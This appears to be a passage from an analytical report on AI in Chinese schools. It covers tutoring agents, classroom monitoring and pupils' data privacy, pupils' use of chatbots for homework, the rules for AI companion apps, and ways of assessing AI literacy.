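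An agent has to be designed to hold back like this, because a chatbot normally gives the answer. Suppose a pupil has to solve 2(x + 3) = 14, multiplies only the x by 2, and gets x = 5.5. An ordinary chatbot would probably print the whole solution, ending with x = 4. A tutoring agent could ask the pupil to put 5.5 into the original equation. The left side comes to 17, not 14, so the pupil can see that something went wrong but still has to find the mistake.

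It isn't clear from Yang's account who checks the generated lessons for errors, or what the teachers do meanwhile. In June 2026, Xinhua described a similar lesson in more detail, at Changshui Experimental High School in Yunnan. More than 40 tenth graders wore headphones and each watched a screen. Some replayed an explanation of a function problem while others had moved on to harder exercises. The system chose each pupil's next questions based on their speed and accuracy. An AI model generates the courses, which cover nine subjects, and an animated "digital human" presents them. The headmaster can follow pupils' progress on a dashboard in real time.

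The mathematics teacher, Li Yan, walked between the desks and helped pupils. Li distrusted the system at first, but now leaves standard explanations and marking to it and spends the time on individual plans and encouragement. One shy pupil said he would ask the AI questions that he wouldn't ask a teacher. Yang made the same point about Qinqing's agent, which "never makes a student feel stupid for asking a basic question". That is an advantage in a class of 40. But Xinhua quoted only people who liked the system, and its best example, a girl who scored 150 out of 150, was above average before she used it.

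Schools can also use tablets while leaving the explaining to teachers. In a Chinese lesson at Miaoqiao Primary School in Fuyang, the city that administers Funan County, pupils answer on tablets and the teacher uses the pattern of answers to decide what to explain again, according to China Education Daily's website. The school spent ten years training its staff to work this way. A school without enough qualified teachers can't copy this approach, which is why Qinqing's version appeals to poor counties.

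Teachers in several provinces told Xinhua that AI works less well in mathematics and physics than in Chinese and English because it often misreads images and formulas. In one poorer area, a class of 50 worked in eight groups, each with at most two tablets. A 2018 directive limits electronic devices to 30% of teaching time to protect children's eyesight, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment*. A school that teaches all its core subjects on tablets would probably exceed that limit.

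Cost is another limit. ChinaTalk reported that Bengbu, also in Anhui, signed a contract with iFlytek that works out to roughly ¥800 ($117) per pupil per year. At that price, a school of Qinqing's size would pay ¥3.2 million a year. Qinqing may well pay less, because it builds its lessons with general-purpose models.

### The rise in university admissions

Yang reported that Qinqing's university admission rate rose from below 60% to 90%, though the 90% figure is unverified. If the school's three grades are the same size, that rise would mean about 400 more school leavers going to university every year.

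How impressive this is depends on what "university" includes. In 2025 only 32% of gaokao candidates in Anhui got into four-year universities, compared with 85% in Shanghai, according to ChinaTalk. If the school's 90% rate counts only four-year universities, it is nearly three times the provincial rate, which is hard to believe for a rural school. If it also counts vocational colleges, which admit about half of China's new students, 90% is good but not extraordinary.

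Several other things could explain a rise, even if both figures are right:

- Colleges may have offered more places, which would lift rates at many schools whatever their teaching methods.
- The school may have attracted stronger pupils. ChinaTalk describes how designated elite schools draw talented children away from the surrounding countryside, and a school that becomes known for its results can benefit in the same way.
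- Fewer weak pupils may have sat the gaokao. If a school counts only those who sit it, the rate goes up when struggling pupils leave or take another route.
- The school may have changed other things too, such as its staff, its hours or the amount of practice for exams.

There is no evidence that Qinqing manipulated its figures. To separate the effect of the AI lessons from these other causes, a researcher would need each year's admission rate, the date the lessons began, pupils' zhongkao scores on entry and results from similar schools nearby. Yang estimates that at least 200 other schools are trying similar systems, so a comparison should be possible. Controlled trials of AI tutors provide much better evidence than one school's record.

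### Monitoring systems already in use

Some schools already collect far more than test answers. The first three examples below come from a white paper by Alibaba Cloud, which sells such technology, as quoted by ChinaTalk. The Chongqing example is from Xinhua, and the one from Pinghu, in Zhejiang, is from a September 2026 report in Jiaxing Daily.

| School | What it collects | What the system looks for | Stated purpose |
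|---|---|---|---|
| Shuanglin Primary, Chengdu | Behaviour and facial expressions, from smart cameras | Attention and participation | Evaluating teaching |
| Zhongguancun No. 3 Primary, Beijing | Classwork, homework, exam results and behaviour | A profile of each pupil, including emotional states | Personalised teaching and assessment |
| Guanggu No. 9 Primary, Wuhan | Psychological assessments of more than 800 pupils | Anxiety, depression and other problems | Early help |
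| Chongqing No. 8 Secondary | Pen strokes and pauses, from digital pens | How a pupil reached an answer | Assessing the process as well as the score |
| Danghu Senior High, Pinghu | Daily data from more than 130 digital modules | Anything unusual | Warning staff early |

It is easier to establish what data these systems collect than what the data mean. A digital pen can time a pause exactly, but it can't show whether the pupil was thinking hard or looking out of the window. A camera can record a frown, but the pupil may be confused, concentrating or short-sighted.

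According to ChinaTalk, the white papers contain a good deal of propaganda, and the equipment in use falls well short of total surveillance. ChinaTalk still finds it telling that the ministry and Alibaba both present such monitoring as desirable. The ministry's white paper of May 2025 favoured using big data to monitor "students' learning, practical activities, and daily lives".

Companies are also connecting schools with homes. In October 2026 Zuoyebang, known for its homework app, presented a system for schools that collects data before, during and after lessons. According to the technology site of Phoenix New Media, the company wants to link this system with its products for learning at home. That could let it follow a child's work both in class and at home.

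### Plans in Guizhou, Yunnan, Shanghai and Beijing

Some of the monitoring that drew the most attention in November 2026 was still only planned. In its review of local plans, Reuters wrote that Guizhou "is integrating" facial recognition and behaviour analysis into classrooms, and that Shanghai "is deploying" systems for monitoring mental and physical health. Yunnan's recordings and Beijing's health monitoring were still to come. Stan made the same distinction, writing that Guizhou "is adding" its system while Yunnan and Beijing "plan" theirs.

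Facial recognition in Guizhou's classrooms could be used to take the register, score each child's attention, or both. Reuters named the techniques but did not say what the system would infer about pupils or who would see the results. Some of the province's schools already use simpler systems. Xinhua's *AI innovates China's education landscape* (2025) describes a middle school in Guiyang, the provincial capital, where pupils answer exercises on tablets and submit them instantly. On 4 December 2026, Guizhou's provincial broadcaster reported on a meeting where the province was still matching schools' needs with AI suppliers, so much of the equipment may not be in place yet. Guizhou also teaches children about the technology. In 2025, a Guiyang primary school's lesson on how face scanning works won a first prize from the provincial education department.

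In Yunnan, AI is to record and analyse lessons in 14,000 classrooms. At 40 pupils per classroom, that would cover about 560,000 children. Kunming Daily's summary of Yunnan's August 2026 plan for AI in education doesn't mention the 14,000 classrooms, so the figure may come from another document or from a part of the plan that the newspaper left out.

Universities already use similar systems, which suggest what the recordings might be for. Peking University's *Sun Yat-sen University's AI-powered Classroom Teaching Evaluation Reform System* describes a platform that analyses teaching materials, writing on the blackboard and recorded exchanges between teacher and students, then gives teachers and administrators immediate feedback. Peking University's *University of Science and Technology of China's Smart Education Analysis System* describes another system, which measures classroom behaviour from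 video. Both mainly evaluate teaching, but recording a lesson also records the students. A standard from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists a "portrait of learning status in class" separately from the analysis of teaching afterwards, and the same cameras could supply both.

"Health monitoring" in Shanghai and Beijing could cover anything from fitness to depression. Yang (2025) reports in *Classroom trials of artificial intelligence tracked* that AI devices at Tsinghua University's affiliated primary school in Beijing measure how hard pupils exercise when they skip rope and suggest improvements. Few parents would object to that, but screening for mental illness, as in Wuhan, is far more sensitive, and a policy that uses one phrase for both is hard to judge. Beijing's schools already have examples to draw on, since the city's digital education centre published a casebook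 in July 2025 that includes AI for assessing pupils and managing campuses.

### What the Action Plan says about pupils' data

The national Action Plan of April 2026 supports most of this in general terms. The Ministry of Education and its partners want schools to establish "student digital records" and use them to adapt learning to each pupil's abilities, characteristics and interests. Big data analysis should produce pupil profiles. Officials should also explore evaluating a pupil's whole course of learning and all five areas of education: moral, intellectual, physical, aesthetic and labour.

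The plan also calls for a data network across departments, regions and platforms, which could draw on terminal devices. It does not specify whether pupils' profiles will go into this network.

Two provisions of the plan are relevant to cameras in schools. One calls for analysing "classroom teaching behavior", as one of the measures to help teachers improve. The other calls for AI to analyse monitoring data for early warnings about campus safety. Neither mentions scoring a child's attention or facial expressions, so a province that does this is going beyond the national text. This wording is narrower than some summaries suggest, including the introduction to the translation by Georgetown's CSET, which refers to "classroom surveillance of teachers and students".

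The plan's safeguards are also general. It requires security assessments, registration of AI systems, technical monitoring and emergency procedures, but it sets no limit on how long schools may keep a pupil's profile and gives parents no right to refuse one. Hunan's plan of November 2026 is a little more specific about risks and aims to guard against AI errors and algorithmic discrimination, according to *18项任务划重点！未来五年湖南将这样推进“人工智能+教育”* (沈, 2026). But it would also assess pupils through "digital portraits" and give officials data dashboards, so schools would collect more data.

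### From brainwave headbands to privacy law

Classroom monitoring was already controversial in China in 2018, when a system at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School drew wide criticism. Its cameras read pupils' expressions and scored their attentiveness in real time, according to Best Practice AI's *China's Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School monitors students through facial recognition cameras*.

The following year, pictures spread of children at a primary school in Jinhua, Zhejiang, wearing headbands made by the company BrainCo. Electrodes measured the brain's electrical activity, and software turned it into a concentration score. A coloured light on the headband showed how attentive the child supposedly was, and teachers and parents could see the results. The local education authority stopped the trial in October 2019 after an online outcry.

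People made much the same complaints as they now make about cameras. Scalp electrodes also pick up fidgeting and muscle movement, so an itchy forehead could lower a child's score. The light showed each child's score to the whole class. Public anger rather than the law stopped the trial, because China did not yet have a comprehensive privacy law.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. Under Article 31, organisations that handle it must get the consent of a parent or guardian and write special rules for it. They may also handle sensitive information only with a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict protection. These rules cover a seven-year-old's homework data as well as photographs of the child's face.

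All of a pupil's data is treated more strictly until age 14, partway through junior high school. After that, biometric and health data remain sensitive, but ordinary homework records usually do not. An eighth-grade class can therefore include some pupils whose parents must consent and others who can consent for themselves.

Rules on facial recognition from the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security followed in June 2025. They require organisations to have a specific purpose and sufficient need for using it, and to assess the effects on privacy beforehand. Where the processing relies on consent, a parent or guardian must give it for a child under 14. Facial recognition can't be the only way to verify identity if another method works equally well, so a school with a face scanner at the gate should also accept something like a card. Face data should normally stay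 on the device, and organisations may keep it only as long as they need it. Organisations that store the faces of 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities, which could apply to a citywide system but not to a single school of 4,000.

The 2025 rules define facial recognition as using a face to identify someone. They may therefore not cover a camera that estimates how many pupils look bored without identifying them. The privacy law would still apply once a school linked the result to a particular child.

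Consent is also weaker protection in a school than in a shop. A parent can leave a shop that scans faces, but may worry that refusing the school's system will annoy the teacher or deprive the child of lessons. Public schools might also argue that some monitoring is part of their legal duties, for which the law does not require consent.

### Help, errors and pressure

The best argument for these systems is that they save teachers time. At Bishan Middle School in Guizhou, a teacher took three to five minutes to mark one English essay, and AI now marks more than 300 in just over ten minutes, Xinhua reported. Marking that many by hand would take at least 15 hours. At Beijing No. 35 High School, AI saves a programming teacher time on checking code, which the teacher uses for lesson planning and individual help, according to Xinhua. Systems like these analyse pupils' work and don't need images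 of their faces.

A Shanghai procurement document shows how easily teaching and monitoring can mix. The buyer wants AI agents to answer questions, analyse learning and recommend materials, which would help teachers and pupils directly. It also wants to combine the data and use it to evaluate quality and run the institution. Information a pupil gave to get help with algebra could then contribute to a judgement about the pupil or the teacher.

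Attention scoring is the hardest of these uses to justify. A class average may show which part of a lesson was dull even if the camera misreads some faces, but only if its mistakes are random. A child who looks down while thinking will get a low score every time, and others will learn to look attentive. That would be easy for pupils like the fifth graders at Beijing's Ritan Middle School who pulled faces for an AI program.

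Mental health screening is harder to dismiss because it can help an individual child so much. The Wuhan school's system identified 15 pupils with unhealthy emotional fluctuations and three with serious problems. The passage ChinaTalk quotes doesn't include error rates, which matter. Suppose 40 of 800 pupils have a serious problem, and a test detects 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 32 children who need help and 76 who don't.

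Wuhan's system flagged only 18 pupils in all, so it can't have raised many false alarms, but it may have missed children. Stanford researchers cited by ChinaTalk found depression in 17.6% of the pupils they surveyed at Chinese boarding schools. Those pupils were a different group and may have taken a different test, but the gap is wide enough to justify a check by doctors. ChinaTalk also objects that long periods away from home are a major cause of the distress that such tools look for. A school with a counsellor to send children to could reasonably reply that it can't change where parents work but can find a child in trouble.

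Teachers also have reason to worry about lesson analysis when the head receives the reports. They may stick to whatever the software scores highly, such as frequent questions and raised hands, and avoid the long silence pupils sometimes need to work on a difficult problem. Supporters can point out that colleagues already sit in on lessons, and that a private report to the teacher after each lesson could be more useful than an inspector's visit once a year.

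## Limits on pupils' own use of AI

Primary pupils in China may not use open-ended generative AI on their own, yet more than half of those surveyed in the summer of 2025 had used generative AI. The rule comes from the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), which one of the ministry's steering committees issued that May. The guide is not a law or regulation, as China Media Project's *AI Joins China's Primary Schools* (2025) pointed out, so it was unclear how strictly each school would apply it.

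### What pupils may do at each stage

In primary school, only teachers may use functions that generate open-ended content, as an aid in class. Junior high pupils may explore the logic of generated content "to a moderate extent". Senior high pupils may do exploratory work that draws on how the technology works.

If the homework is an essay on whether to ban cars from the town centre, a fifth grader should write it without a chatbot, though the teacher could generate a sample essay on the classroom screen and discuss it with the class. An eighth grader could ask a chatbot for an argument and look for gaps in it. An eleventh grader could also reword the request, compare the answers and try to explain why they differ.

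The committee didn't define "open-type" functions or "independently". A general chatbot is clearly open-ended, but it is unclear whether the picture-book generators that the same guide recommends for younger pupils are too. It is also unclear whether a parent in the next room counts as supervision.

News reports have made the rule sound narrower than its wording. Zou (2026), in *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds*, wrote that primary pupils can't use such tools independently "for completing assignments", but the guide's sentence doesn't mention assignments. Read literally, it also stops a nine-year-old from making up stories alone with Doubao. However, the sentence appears in a passage about uses in schools, so it may not apply at home.

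The guide also has rules for adults, and some are much firmer than others.

| Who | Firm bans include | Things to avoid include |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Replacing their teaching with AI, using AI directly to answer pupils' questions, entering personal data or exam questions | Grading pupils directly from AI output, relying too much on AI plagiarism detectors |
| Pupils | Cheating with AI | Simply copying AI text into homework, using AI in tests, leaving creative or personal work to it, entering personal information |
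| Parents | None | Entering sensitive family information, neglecting a child's emotional needs |

Local education departments are to keep a "whitelist" of AI tools that schools may use and update it as tools change. Schools are to supervise use and set different rules for different ages. For homework, the committee asked pupils only to avoid "simply copying", so older pupils may get a lot of help from AI without breaking the rules.

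### What pupils do

The best figures come from the China Youth and Children Research Center, which surveyed pupils between June and August 2025. Sun Hongyan, who led the work, wrote in the journal People's Education that the team questioned 8,563 pupils in Beijing, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Henan, Sichuan, Shaanxi and Liaoning. The team used multistage random sampling, which makes the sample better than an online poll, but the survey covered only those seven regions.

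More than 60% of the pupils had used AI, and nearly one in five used it regularly. Zou also reported that 71% "among the respondents" used it for homework, for example to look things up or get ideas. The 60% and 71% figures can't both be shares of all pupils, because more would then have used AI for homework than had used it at all. The 71% is probably a share of those who had used AI, which would mean that between 43% and 50% of all pupils had used it for homework.

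Looking something up is very different from having AI do homework. Sun found that 16.8% had AI write their homework, and 19.7% didn't consider this cheating. If the 16.8% refers only to AI users, the share of all pupils is between 10% and 12%. Pupils may also have been reluctant to admit using AI this way, so the true figure could be higher.

The survey shows how common the behaviour already was when the committee wrote its rule. It doesn't show that the guide failed, because the survey began only weeks after the guide came out, and some of the primary pupils who had used AI may have done so with a teacher or parent.

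Use has probably grown since then. China Youth Daily's *近九成中小学生用AI写过作业自从有了AI，家长更闹心了* (2026), an item from the state broadcaster's website, reports that nearly nine in ten pupils have used AI for homework. But it doesn't name the survey behind the figure, so it is weak evidence of how fast use grew.

China Youth Daily reported that senior high pupils were the most likely to use AI for homework, while primary pupils were more likely than older ones to create things with it, chat with it or confide in it. A rule aimed at primary pupils' assignments would therefore leave out much of what they use AI for.

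Pupils under pressure were also more likely to have AI write their homework. The rate was 7.1 percentage points higher among pupils with a very heavy study load than among those with a very light one, and 11.7 points higher among pupils with high psychological stress than among those with low stress. Sun treats the study load as a cause, but the effect could partly run the other way, since pupils who skip the practice may find later work harder.

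### Enforcement at school and at home

A school or district can control the tools it provides, as Minhang does on its course platform, but AI use in homework is much harder to control. 科普中国's *追踪 2.6 万中学生后发现，使用 AI 会让考试成绩大幅下滑！* (2026), an article about a study that linked AI use to lower exam marks, notes that teachers can ban AI in class but can hardly know how pupils work after class.

Some pupils' use of AI is easy to spot. A teacher at Beijing No. 20 High School described one who had copied out the chatbot's closing offer to rewrite the text in a child's voice. But a ninth grader told Beijing Daily that she reworded an AI essay to hide its source, and her father found out only from the app's history.

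Asking pupils about their work is likely to catch more AI use than software does. A junior high teacher in the same article received a holiday essay about Qufu, Confucius's home town, from a pupil who didn't know where Confucius came from. A mother in Beijing asked her daughter to explain a perfect answer to a hard maths problem, and the girl couldn't. A teacher with 40 essays to mark can question only a few pupils this way, but doesn't falsely accuse a child who simply writes well.

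Parents can see more of pupils' AI use than teachers can, if they are at home. Zou quoted Ning Dan, head of a village primary school in Hunan, who said many pupils use their grandparents' phones because their parents work in distant cities. Rural pupils in the survey were 2.1 points more likely than urban ones to have AI write their homework, and 5.1 points more likely to want to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves. These gaps are modest, but home supervision is weakest where pupils are somewhat more inclined to rely on AI.

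Weak enforcement also puts honest pupils at a disadvantage. One Beijing mother asked why her child's notebook of corrected mistakes was so much thicker than other children's. The child told her that the others photographed the questions and copied the answers, China Youth Daily reported. In Huangshi, a city in Hubei, a pupil complained that the teacher was praising classmates who did this.

### What AI companies must do

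The strictest duties apply to AI companions, services that imitate a person and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies took effect on 15 July 2026. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14.

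Companies must also take steps to identify minors and put them in a "minors' mode" with time limits and regular reminders that they are talking to a machine. Parents must be able to see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

These rules don't cover homework help or other learning and question-answering services unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. That distinction is hard to apply to a general chatbot, because a child can ask Doubao for an essay and then tell it about a quarrel with a friend. Zhang Ying, writing in Internet Law Review shortly before the rules took effect, doubted that sorting services by type could work, since general chatbots can also create emotional dependence. In Sun's survey, 46.4% of pupils said they wanted to turn only to AI when something was troubling them. Many of them were probably using general chatbots.

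Age checks were still weak a month after the rules began. Beijing News tested eight companion apps in August 2026. Six let the reporter into adult mode with one tap on the notice about minors' mode. The other two asked for an identity number but not a face scan, so a child could enter a relative's number. A ninth grader told the paper that she had used her mother's, father's and sister's numbers on one app, and that she chatted for two or three hours on school days. In one app's minors' mode, a character still played along when the reporter posed as her boyfriend.

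Some companies have done more. People's Daily Overseas Edition found apps that now require a guardian's details or block minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. But a time limit works only if the app can identify the user as a child. Face scans would make it harder for children to get around the limit with a borrowed identity number, but they would also mean collecting more sensitive data from children and adults.

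The fines are small. When no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation faces at most ¥100,000 (about $15,000), or ¥200,000 if it endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. The lower maximum equals 4,000 monthly subscriptions to one app that Beijing News tested, at ¥25 each. Regulators can also suspend new registrations or stop the service, which should worry a company more.

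The Cybersecurity Association of China issued a voluntary standard for generative AI in general, which took effect in December 2025. It recommends age checks and a minors' mode, and advises against generative AI in voice devices made for children under eight. ByteDance's Douyin subsidiary, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it. The main text doesn't recommend that chatbots refuse to write a pupil's homework.

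AI companies can switch off homework functions. During the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, in June 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese chatbots had disabled or restricted answers to photographed questions. Such a block is practical for the few hours when candidates across the country are sitting the exam. On an ordinary evening, it would also stop adults from using the function, unless the company could reliably identify children.

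Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar who helped draft the association's standard, argued in 2025 that minors' modes rely too much on restriction. Liu wants AI systems to detect risks and adjust their protection to each child. Fang, Wu and Yang (2026) also favour moving from general limits to more freedom as children get older. A chatbot built this way could give a ten-year-old hints where it gives an adult the full solution. But it would need a lot of information about the child, and companies would lose some pupils to apps that just give the answer.

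### Banning AI or guiding its use

The teacher in Huangshi responded to the copying by banning AI for homework altogether. A ban is easy to understand, and honest pupils can see that the teacher is on their side. It also suits younger children, who have less self-control.

The ninth grader who disguised her essay and the pupils with borrowed phones fit Cai Ke's warning that bans push AI use out of sight. But hiding AI use takes effort, so a ban might still reduce copying even if some pupils evade it. Nobody seems to have compared similar classes with and without a ban, which would be needed to settle the question.

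Guidance can fail too. One mother told Beijing Daily that a strict ban hadn't worked, so she and her son agreed that he would write first and then let AI improve the draft. His teacher later circled the last paragraph of one of his essays, which was the chatbot's offer to make the text livelier. Another family seems to have had more success with a narrower rule that allows AI at most three times a week, for 20 minutes each time, and only for looking things up and organising mistakes. The mother in that family supervises, which a parent working in another province can't do.

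In 2025, the China National Academy of Educational Sciences collected 650,000 responses from pupils, parents and teachers. Many parents feared that children would fall behind without AI but become dependent on it if they used it. About half had noticed something negative after their child used AI for homework, and 35% thought the child had become worse at solving problems alone. These are parents' impressions rather than test results, but they help explain why parents hesitate.

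Sun proposes that pupils mark the steps where AI helped and that families and schools set aside AI-free study time. Marking might work with the fifth of pupils who see nothing wrong in AI-written homework, since they have less reason to hide it. It won't catch pupils who know they are cheating. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the ban on independent use for younger children, require older pupils to say how they used AI, and have both groups do some of their writing in class. Less homework might also help, if Sun is right about the study load.

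### Promoting AI while restricting it

Teaching children about AI is compatible with limiting what they do with it alone. A fourth grader can train a gesture recogniser in class without having a chatbot write an essay at home. The guide's limit also fits the literacy framework's emphasis on pupils' own thinking.

Official practice is less consistent. Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (June 2026) opens with a sixth grader in Shenyang who uses Doubao on difficult maths questions. She does most of the work herself and has AI check her mistakes. This is sensible, but it appears to break the rule for primary pupils if she does it without an adult. A parent who reads such a story could easily conclude that the rule doesn't matter.

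The guide is also inconsistent about AI tutors. It forbids teachers to use AI directly to answer pupils' questions, yet it recommends AI "digital teachers" that answer questions in places short of staff, with people handling the complex ones. Funan County Qinqing High School and a critic of its AI agents could therefore both cite the guide in support of their positions.

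## How AI literacy will be tested

Provinces must now assess pupils' AI literacy, but the Ministry of Education has given them no test or pass mark. In the notice issued with the literacy framework, the ministry told them to add AI literacy to two existing systems. The first, education quality assessment, measures how well schools and local authorities are doing, which requires only a sample of pupils. The second, comprehensive quality evaluation, is the record a school keeps of each pupil's conduct, activities and abilities, so every child must be assessed. Provinces must also monitor AI literacy regularly at each stage of schooling.

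Some schools already keep such records digitally. Sixth graders at Jinji Central School in Ningxia, a small region in the north-west, get reports based on fitness tests, classroom data, homework and digital reading. China Education Daily quoted a pupil who had concluded from the data that they should exercise more. A system like this could easily count AI lessons attended or questions put to a chatbot, but neither count would measure whether a pupil can spot a wrong answer.

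The ministry encourages performance-based assessment, in which pupils work on a realistic problem and teachers judge both the process and the result. It suggests set tasks, case studies and practical work with AI. But it does not require this method, so a province could probably satisfy the order with a multiple-choice test.

According to China Education Daily, paper tests can't directly measure values or higher-order thinking, and it is hard to tell whether work reflects a pupil's own thought. Cai Ke of Minzu University thinks the ministry has confronted both problems by favouring performance tasks. These tasks help assess values and higher-order thinking, but they make it harder to identify the pupil's own thought because the pupil has access to a chatbot.

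### What a task could look like

The ministry's order contains no sample task, so this one is invented. Eighth graders are asked how a school canteen that serves 600 pupils could throw away less food. They have ten minutes to plan their work without AI and 25 minutes to work with a chatbot that saves the conversation. They then write a recommendation and answer a teacher's questions for three minutes.

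Their materials include an AI-written report with two traps. The first is a claim that the canteen wastes 300 kilograms of food a day, based on each pupil leaving about 50 grams of lunch, when the correct total is 30 kilograms. The second is a recommendation to use cameras that recognise each child's face and record what is left on the plate.

| What the teacher marks | Marks | What earns full marks |
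|---|---|---|
| The plan made without AI | 4 | Names the information needed and says which parts to give to AI |
| Instructions to the chatbot | 3 | Explains the task clearly and follows up weak answers |
| Checking | 5 | Finds the tenfold error and corrects everything that depends on it |
| Effects on people | 3 | Sees the privacy problem and suggests a less intrusive way to measure waste |
| Explanation and answers | 5 | Justifies the main choices and adapts them when the teacher changes a fact |

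A pupil who leaves the incorrect figure of 300 kilograms in a polished report would lose most of the marks for checking, and could score much lower than a pupil whose report is clumsily written but has the right figure.

Under the framework, pupils are meant to work with AI, so the marker should assess the pupil's decisions rather than look for work done without it. The early plan and the saved conversation show many of these decisions. The conversation doesn't prove that the pupil understood the work, because a pupil can type "find the mistakes in this report" and copy the reply. That is a sensible instruction, but the pupil should then be able to confirm any mistake the AI finds. To check this, the teacher could ask how much food the canteen would waste if half the pupils brought lunch from home. A pupil who understood the calculation will soon get to 15 kilograms.

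Questioning a class of 40 this way takes two hours. Questioning a whole grade of junior high pupils nationwide would take more than 900,000 hours, not counting the time needed to read the recommendations. A second teacher should also mark some of the work independently, because if the two often disagree, a pupil's score depends too much on who did the marking. The method is therefore practical for a sample of pupils or an occasional class project, but testing everyone this way each year would take a great deal of staff time.

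### Entrance exams in Ningxia and Gansu

Reuters reports that Ningxia and Gansu plan to include AI literacy in entrance exams by 2027, but doesn't specify which exam, how many marks or what format. It is more likely to be the zhongkao, which determines admission to senior high school, than the gaokao, the college entrance exam, because provinces and cities have much more control over the zhongkao.

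Gansu's published plans suggest something milder than an entrance exam. In the summer of 2026, five provincial departments issued an "AI + Education" plan for 2026–2030. Summaries in China Education Daily and Gansu Daily report that AI literacy will go into each pupil's digital comprehensive quality record, and neither mentions an entrance exam. Gansu may have announced an exam elsewhere, or Reuters may have counted the record itself, since senior high schools can consider it in admissions.

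A scored exam in 2027 is harder to justify because Gansu will not require AI lessons until that autumn, when schools must begin teaching at least eight class hours a year from the middle grades of primary school upwards. Pupils who sit the zhongkao in summer 2027 would be tested on lessons their schools did not yet have to provide.

The best clue for Ningxia comes from its capital, Yinchuan. Under the city's zhongkao reform, pupils get a grade for information technology that doesn't count towards their total score, according to an article on Xinhua's website. The reform starts with pupils who were in eighth grade in autumn 2025 and will take the exam in 2027, the year Reuters gave. If Yinchuan tests AI as part of information technology, the result won't count towards the total that pupils compete on.

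The city also has experience of practical exams. The Yinchuan Education Bureau's *2024年银川市初中学业水平考试音乐、美术、书法、综合实践等科目考试方案（试行）* (2024), its rules for minor zhongkao subjects, had schools run the music test themselves. A pupil could earn 40 points for singing a song the teacher picked from a list of 14, 30 for sight-singing and 30 for a performance, either live or on a recent video. The school recorded only a pass or a fail, and the pass mark was 60. An AI exam could work in much the same way, but without the video option, because nobody could tell whether a person or an AI tool was helping the pupil off camera.

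An official in the ministry's basic education department warned against turning the framework into new exam-oriented criteria that would add to pupils' workload, Xinhua reported. A written AI paper that counted towards the zhongkao total would conflict with that warning. Schools would drill pupils on what is easiest to mark, such as the definition of supervised learning, and pupils would have one more scored subject to revise. Parents in Yinchuan want fewer scored subjects, and some parents of eighth graders persuaded the city to start its reform early. A pass-or-fail practical test run by the school would conflict much less with the official's warning.

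There is still a case for an exam that counts, because teachers are less likely to replace an AI lesson with mathematics if pupils will lose marks for it. A test that everyone passes changes little. But an exam is fair only once all pupils have had the lessons. More than 80% of Ningxia's schools offered AI-related courses by November 2026, which could leave almost a fifth without any. Until all schools offer them, a practical test that pupils can retake seems the better choice.

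### The tests that exist

Selena Guo of China Policy told Reuters that mature, widely adopted ways of scoring AI competency in compulsory education "are still being built". For now, researchers can use self-rating questionnaires, knowledge tests or performance tasks.

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to test AI literacy. Pupils read statements such as "I can tell when an AI answer is wrong" and rate themselves from one to five. A pupil who has never noticed a chatbot's mistake may honestly choose five, while one who catches mistakes every week may choose three because they know how easy mistakes are to miss. A good AI course can lower pupils' ratings by showing them how many mistakes they had missed.

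Researchers often report a figure called Cronbach's alpha as evidence that a questionnaire is reliable. Alpha is higher when pupils' answers to different questions are consistent, but it doesn't show whether pupils overrate or underrate themselves. If overconfident pupils choose five for every statement and modest ones choose three, alpha will be high even if the modest pupils are more capable.

Knowledge tests have right answers, so pupils cannot raise their scores by overrating their own abilities. However, a pupil who can define machine learning may still believe whatever a chatbot writes. Performance tasks come closest to measuring AI literacy as the ministry defines it, but they cost the most to mark.

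One Chinese programme combines knowledge tests with performance tasks. *AI core competencies evaluation for elementary and secondary school students* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85,276 pupils took part in 2025, about 85% of them aged 8 to 12. The lower levels are standard tests on paper or computer. At the higher levels, pupils submit a project and a research report, then defend them before experts, who can tell quite quickly whether a pupil understands the work.

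The detailed results are from the lower levels and cover 2,239 pupils in six provinces of eastern China who took each of the first three Python programming tests.

| Python test | Passed | Rated excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 99.9% | 51.9% |
| Level 2 | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| Level 3 | 96.9% | 33.0% |

Liu and colleagues take the high pass rates as a sign that the difficulty suits the pupils. But a test that nearly everyone passes can't identify those who need help, and the table excludes anyone who stopped after one or two levels. The tests also measure programming, which isn't part of the ministry's definition of AI literacy.

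The team also tested 21 senior high pupils before and after a one-semester course on building a smart car. Their average rose from 46.8 to 53.5 out of 78. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the course rather than from other lessons or from having seen a similar test before. The score for working and innovating with AI, the part closest to the ministry's core idea, rose only from 29.3 to 29.8 out of 44, which could easily be chance.

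The largest reported gain is implausible. The score for social responsibility rose by 15.3 points, more than twice the rise in the total. A question could count towards several areas but only once towards the total, so pupils must have lost more than eight points on the remaining questions. Liu and colleagues don't mention such a fall. The statistical test result they report for this gain is also impossible given the spread of the scores. They published no reliability figures, and they were assessing their own programme. The study shows that large-scale testing is possible in China, but it is poor evidence of how AI-literate Chinese pupils are.

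Competitions are an even worse guide to the average pupil. About 46,000 young people entered the first national youth AI contest in 2026, which had separate events for basic knowledge and for using AI tools. All six finalists from Ningxia won prizes, according to Science and Technology Daily, but 1,186 pupils from the region had entered, presumably among the keenest. Gansu wants at least 30,000 pupils a year to take part in science and AI contests. The province will be able to report that number easily in 2030, but it will be very little help in judging the AI literacy of pupils who don't take part.

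### PISA 2029

PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds' knowledge and skills, could provide an outside check. In 2029 it will include an assessment of media and AI literacy. Pupils will work in a simulated environment with websites, social media and generative AI tools, and will have to judge how credible information is and use the tools responsibly. The assessment's design draws on the framework that the OECD wrote with the European Commission.

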